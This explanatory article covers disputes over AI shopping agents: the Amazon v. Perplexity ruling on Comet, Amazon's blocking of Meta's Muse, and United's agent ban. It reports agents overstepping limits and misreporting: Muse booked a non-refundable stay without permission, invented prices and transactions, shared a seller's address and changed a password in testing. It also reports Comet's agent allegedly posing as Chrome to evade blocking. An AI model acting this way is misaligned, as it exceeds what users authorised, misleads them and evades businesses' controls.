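Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Suppose Anna opens Comet on her laptop, signs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to find a suitcase. The browser loads a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. The browser on her laptop carries out that step, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

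Amazon says it told Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that their agents must not enter its store covertly, according to Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. The main dispute was over the user-agent string, the text a browser uses to identify itself. Amazon could have blocked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser if the string had revealed it. Amazon alleges that the agent claimed to be Google's Chrome browser instead. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

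Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and under a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information that way. It also has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

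In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending, though she had indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also spent well over $5,000, partly on staff time to build tools that detect and block Comet. The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, as the US law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains.

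Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set the injunction aside on 4 August. Their ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reads "whoever" to mean people and companies, so the Assistant, a tool, cannot break this law. The court then had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. In Smith's view, the user entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots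 from the user's computer and sending instructions back.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's own. It relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent inside Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court had assumed access in that case and focused its analysis on authorization. Perplexity relied on a case about a browser extension that passively copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. Smith didn't find that a perfect match either, because the Assistant does more than copy data.

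Smith also had a reason to read the law narrowly. It is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's conduct were illegal access, a customer like Anna could be guilty of helping with it. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges. Amazon said the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which Smith considered too abstract. Of the security risks Amazon's expert described, only one involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon's.

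The reasoning depends heavily on the route the data took. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers and shown Anna the results, the model could have chosen the same clicks, but Perplexity's computers would have contacted Amazon's. Smith leaves open a different result if the facts differ, including how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant.

### What the ruling leaves open

Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit in August to review the decision. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

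That ended the dispute over the injunction, but the lawsuit continues. The judges decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to prove access, and no trial has taken place. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as causing damage. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its contract with its users. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, so Amazon can keep trying to block them by technical means.

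Amazon soon changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new complaint as relying more on contract law than on hacking law.

Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss Amazon's suit. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. If employees sent the Assistant to Amazon themselves, Perplexity would find it harder to argue that only its customers had accessed the store.

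The judge then narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would protect Perplexity less on those devices if the Assistant connects to Amazon differently there.

### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for people without technical skills, on 8 September 2026. It can send emails, fill in forms, book travel and shop. Amazon began blocking it on the night of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon out, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). When customers sent Muse to the store, Amazon told them in pop-ups that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted.

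Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it that Muse would visit the store, and that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. It also said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said when it launched Muse that credentials go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* notes that Muse can generate a single-use card for payment through Stripe's Link wallet.

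Secure storage may keep a password out of the AI model's reach, but it doesn't help Amazon tell whether Anna or her agent has signed in, so Amazon has a good case on that point. Its argument that agents should need a shop's permission in advance, as food delivery apps do, is weaker. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which shops on other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon's agent may therefore shop on a brand's website without the brand's advance permission.

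Amazon might also have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than against Perplexity. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with its own browser. Meta's computers may therefore contact Amazon's directly. Meta could still argue that the user is the one who accesses Amazon and that Muse is only a tool. The Ninth Circuit has not decided such a case, and Amazon has declined to say whether it will sue.

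Money is at stake as well as security. In the earlier lawsuit, Perplexity argued that Amazon's real concern was advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon denied this and said its reputation would suffer if customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery, according to Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Both explanations could be true, because an agent that ignores the recommendations on Amazon's pages misses useful offers along with paid placements.

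Publishers have a similar interest. Digital Content Next, whose members include The New York Times and the BBC's commercial studios, supported Amazon in court. It argued that advertisers pay to reach people, and that publishers can't measure their audiences if agents look like human subscribers.

### Bookings and messages nobody approved

Muse's first months gave businesses some reason to be cautious. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a November Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, draws on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by the agent. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others said it had described transactions that never took place, or had cost them money by inventing prices for products they bought.

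Another employee received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather, although he had never discussed banking with Muse. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were somebody else's or made up. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". It said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model had made things up, and that the company had already dealt with them.

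The posts don't show how often Muse makes such mistakes. Many came from a group where employees report problems, so they contain more failures than ordinary use would. But Meta says that Muse asks before it completes a purchase, so its safeguards should prevent failures like the Airbnb case.

Part of Muse's safeguard is a second agent that monitors what Muse plans to do and in certain cases makes it ask for authorization, according to Meta's launch announcement, as reported in Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*. AP2 instead uses ordinary code for the equivalent step. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said it was impossible to promise that Muse would never make a mistake.

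A single-use card wouldn't have prevented the Airbnb booking either, because the first charge goes through whether or not the user wanted the stay. If Airbnb refused agents, it would have blocked that booking, but also every agent booking that users wanted.

Broad permissions also caused trouble for Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber in Toronto who let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse gave a buyer Robb's address, accepted a price he had not approved and arranged a pickup while he was out, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*. The item was a keyboard, reportedly sold for 15 Canadian dollars. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported that Muse could do this because Robb had given it standing permission to send Marketplace messages. Robb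 had expected Muse to ask again before anyone came to his building.

Muse therefore stayed within its technical permissions but did something Robb had not agreed to. Permission to reply to buyers lets an agent send a home address as well as "yes, it's still available." A separate prompt before sharing an address would have helped, but only if Meta had foreseen that sharing one was riskier than sending other replies.

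Meta knew of some problems before the launch. According to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, Muse changed a user's password without permission in one test, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided in August to release it despite the risks. Meta disputes that pressure from a rival led to the decision and says it delayed the product for several months to get it right.

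Meta's terms make users responsible for what the agent does. In Britain, where Muse arrived on 24 November, the competition regulator made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care", according to *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (Media Drum World, 2026). This gives British users an argument against Meta if Meta was careless, though Meta also warns in its terms that Muse may not complete actions as intended. The consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether the usual card protections cover purchases through an AI platform.

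Britain's financial regulator says Meta also turned down a joint test of Muse. A few days before the launch, another agent had bought nine small pizzas without a card in the regulator's test programme. Lloyds Bank had agreed limits on what the agent could spend per transaction and per month, which capped how much a mistaken order could cost the customer.

### United's ban

United announced its ban on 11 November 2026. Its website terms now define an automated agent as any software that acts with full or partial autonomy to search, book, buy or manage items on its website or app, or to copy data from them. The definition applies even if a person supervises the agent and approves each action, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. Such software needs written permission from United, which has not yet given it to any outside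 AI agent.

Ordinary browsers are exempt when a person uses them, as are assistive technology and search engines that index public pages. Anna could therefore buy a United ticket herself in Comet, but she couldn't let the Assistant buy it. She may also ask an AI model to plan her trip, as long as it doesn't open United's website or app.

The ban also applies to other companies that sell United tickets. According to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, travel agencies and booking platforms may not let third-party agents book United flights for customers, and they need United's permission to use their own AI tools for this. If Anna's $380 flight to Lisbon were with United, her agent would break the rules by booking it on the travel website, even if that website allowed agents.

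United enforces this through its contract of carriage, its agreement with passengers. The contract now prohibits AI agents from making, changing or servicing bookings and from buying related products. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United says it will cancel such bookings without notice. Colhoun says only that United has reserved the right to do so. Bookings that agents made before 11 November remain valid.

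Anna would therefore bear much of the risk. A payment system can prove a customer's consent to a seller, but it can't make the seller accept an agent. United could still cancel her ticket because an agent had filled in the form, even if her bank had approved the payment and her signed mandate showed that she wanted this exact flight.

United gives two main reasons for its ban. The first is security. A customer who shares a login with an outside agent may expose sensitive information, and the agent might make unintended purchases, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. The Muse incidents make this concern credible, but the concern applies less well to agents that don't use the customer's airline account. Muse can book flights through Duffel, a British company connected to airlines' systems, according to Libertatea's *Meta lansează Muse, agentul AI care rezervă biletele de avion*,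 a Romanian news report. It can then pay with a single-use card. An agent that books this way may not need an airline password, but United's ban also covers indirect bookings.

The second reason concerns check-in, when passengers must confirm that their bags contain no banned items, such as explosives. United says a person has to do this and argues that automated check-in could violate federal aviation rules, though it doesn't claim that the authorities have banned AI-assisted booking.

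Anna's agent could give this confirmation, but it doesn't know what she has packed. If she has forgotten that there is a can of camping fuel in her bag, reading the question might remind her, and she loses that chance if the agent answers for her. This check needs a person more than most of the others do, because it depends on something only the traveller can see. That is a reason for the agent to ask Anna at check-in, but it doesn't explain why an agent can't search for fares or buy a ticket weeks earlier.

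United's commercial reasons explain the wider ban better. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said at an event in Chicago, "I don't want to create another middleman." Airlines already deal with Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, says United doesn't want another intermediary, possibly a more powerful one. He also says flight searches cost airlines money, so a surge of searches by agents would be expensive.

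JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry in part that AI companies could eventually ask to be paid for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). The security concerns may still be sincere, but a ban limited to shared passwords and check-in would have addressed most of them, and United chose a much broader one.

### Businesses that let agents in

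Other businesses admit agents but limit what they can do. On 6 October, Southwest launched a ChatGPT plugin that lets customers search and compare its flights, but they complete the purchase on Southwest's website. Because people still have to check out themselves, Southwest's policy is closer to United's than it first appears. Delta and American have also made allowances for AI-assisted transactions, though their policies differ, according to Travel Noire.

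Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has gone further. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta's viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, announced a partnership to let Muse check out with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores. In Britain, Muse's partners include Sainsbury's, Argos and ASOS. Users can link their accounts with some retailers so that Muse can reorder their usual shopping.

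| Business | What an outside agent may do | Who completes the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nothing on its store without permission | The customer |
| United | Nothing on its website or app, or through agencies, without written permission | The customer |
| Southwest | Search and compare flights in ChatGPT | The customer, on Southwest's website |
| Shopify stores | Check out with Shop Pay, under the partnership with Muse | The agent, after the user's approval |
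| Muse's British retail partners | Browse and, with some, reorder from a linked account | The agent, after the user's approval |

The last two rows rely on Meta's statement that Muse asks for approval before a purchase. When Muse does ask, the shop lets the agent search and fill in forms, but the customer still makes the final decision. When it doesn't, as in the Airbnb report, a shop that has agreed to deal with Muse at least knows whom to contact.

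### Millions of downloads, four rides

Refusal costs a business little if few customers want to buy through agents, and the figures seem to conflict on this.

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million US downloads of Muse | First two weeks after 8 September | People who installed the app |
| 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users | October | Installations and regular use of any kind |
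| More than 10 million downloads | By mid-November | Installations |
| 500 Uber Eats orders and four Uber rides by agents | Week of Halloween | Completed orders at one company |

The first figure comes from the Los Angeles Times, the second from The Indian Express and the third from The Straits Times. The Uber figures are in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, which also reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries that week. Agents accounted for about one in 635,000 of them. The estimate Mastercard cited is far higher, at 0.4% of online purchases, but it uses a much looser measure than orders the agent placed itself.

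These numbers can all be true, because someone who downloads Muse may use it for emails, reminders or research and never let it buy anything. The Business Times notes that consumers mostly use such tools to research products. If 1% of October's 1.8 million daily users bought something through Muse each day, they would make 126,000 purchases a week. If one in 250 of those purchases was an Uber order, Uber would get about 500 orders a week.

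Uber is also a poor place to look for customers who use agents. Its app already stores the user's card and address, and ordering a ride takes a few taps, so an agent saves little effort. An agent helps more with booking a flight, which can take an hour of comparing fares. Zuckerberg said that demand for Muse was so high that he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits, according to a headline in Fortune. This suggests that people do spend money through Muse, but it doesn't show how much they spend or on what.

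Uber, too, can count only the agents it recognises, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser on the customer's laptop could look like the customer. United has the same problem. It has detected relatively few bookings by agents, according to The Wall Street Journal's report as summarised by Travel Noire. Even if the true number were ten times Uber's count, agents would have placed only about one in 63,000 of its orders that week, so for now a business can refuse agents and lose very few sales.

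### Barrier or bargaining position?

Amazon has not ruled out a deal with the makers of outside agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that he expected to work with such agents over time. In April 2026 he said that Amazon was talking to their makers about improving the experience, since the agents often got prices wrong. Amazon has also said that it is in direct talks with Meta. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) treats the rules for agents and how money will change hands between platforms as open questions. United's terms likewise allow agents with written permission, though United has not yet admitted one.

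Whether a business gains by refusing agents depends more on what customers do when it turns their agent away than on how many customers use agents. Suppose an airline earns $40 on a ticket and an agent company would charge it $8 per booking. The airline would keep $32 per booking if it admitted agents, or $40 from each customer who booked by hand and nothing from each who switched to a competitor if it refused them. Refusing earns more if fewer than one in five customers switch, because 0.2 × $40 = $8. These figures are invented and leave out the costs of security and extra searches, but they show why an airline might hold out for a lower fee. At $2 per booking, it would gain by refusing only if fewer than one in twenty switched.

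Agents could increase the share of travellers who switch to another airline. A person may put up with United's website when it is awkward because they have already spent time there. An agent banned from the site can choose the next airline on its list in seconds, and the traveller might never learn that United had a suitable flight. But frequent flyers with United miles and people on routes where United has little competition are more likely to book the flight themselves.

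Amazon can probably refuse agents for longer than an airline can, because many shoppers start there and have their payment details saved. Admitting an agent could also cost it advertising revenue, on top of any fee, since the agent would skip the pages where Amazon sells ads. A deal would have to cover that loss, perhaps by giving Amazon a share of sales or a say in which products the agent shows.

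Amazon and United therefore seem to be refusing agents mostly as a bargaining position, and will most likely end up allowing them under certain conditions. They would probably require agents to identify themselves, since both companies' complaints depend on knowing when software is acting. Registration with a card network could meet that demand, and a delegated login could replace the shared password that United objects to. Neither would settle who gets paid or resolve Kirby's objection to middlemen, since an agent with perfect credentials is still one. If United values its direct relationship with customers above almost everything else, its ban could last much longer than the security reasons for it.

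Other companies may also refuse for reasons a fee wouldn't address. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents too, according to Engadget. A bank that lets an outside agent into customers' accounts risks far more than a mistaken order.

### Agents that hide

A ban works best against agents that identify themselves. United can refuse an agent that signs its requests with a registered key, because the signature shows that it is an agent, but one that poses as a person is harder to recognize. The more often businesses use identification to refuse agents, the more reason developers have to leave it out. The Perplexity dispute began over whether an agent should identify itself.

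Amazon blocked Muse, although it says that Muse didn't identify itself. A website can recognise an agent by other signs, such as the network addresses of the data centre it runs in, so an agent in Meta's cloud is probably easier to spot than one on Anna's laptop. Comet uses her own computer and internet connection, so Amazon has to look for subtler differences in behaviour. It detected Comet once, but the cost it reported to the court for building detection tools suggests that this takes continued work. Free agents that people run themselves are even harder to stop, because there is no company to send a complaint to.

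Contracts cover some of the agents that detection misses. Amazon's conditions bind the shopper but not Meta. United's terms are written to bind the user, the agent's operator and the person the agent acts for, though a court might not agree that an AI company has accepted a contract because its software opened a page. By 14 November, United had not named any AI agents in its robots.txt file, where websites list the pages that automated visitors should avoid. A developer whose software checked only that file would have found no objection specific to AI agents.

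The threat of a cancelled ticket may be enough to stop an honest customer from using an agent. Anna would rather spend ten minutes booking by hand than arrive at the airport without a seat. A criminal who uses an agent to buy tickets with stolen cards has already broken more serious rules, and can buy another ticket with another card if United cancels the first. The ban adds little protection against that agent beyond the bot detection and card checks that United would need anyway.
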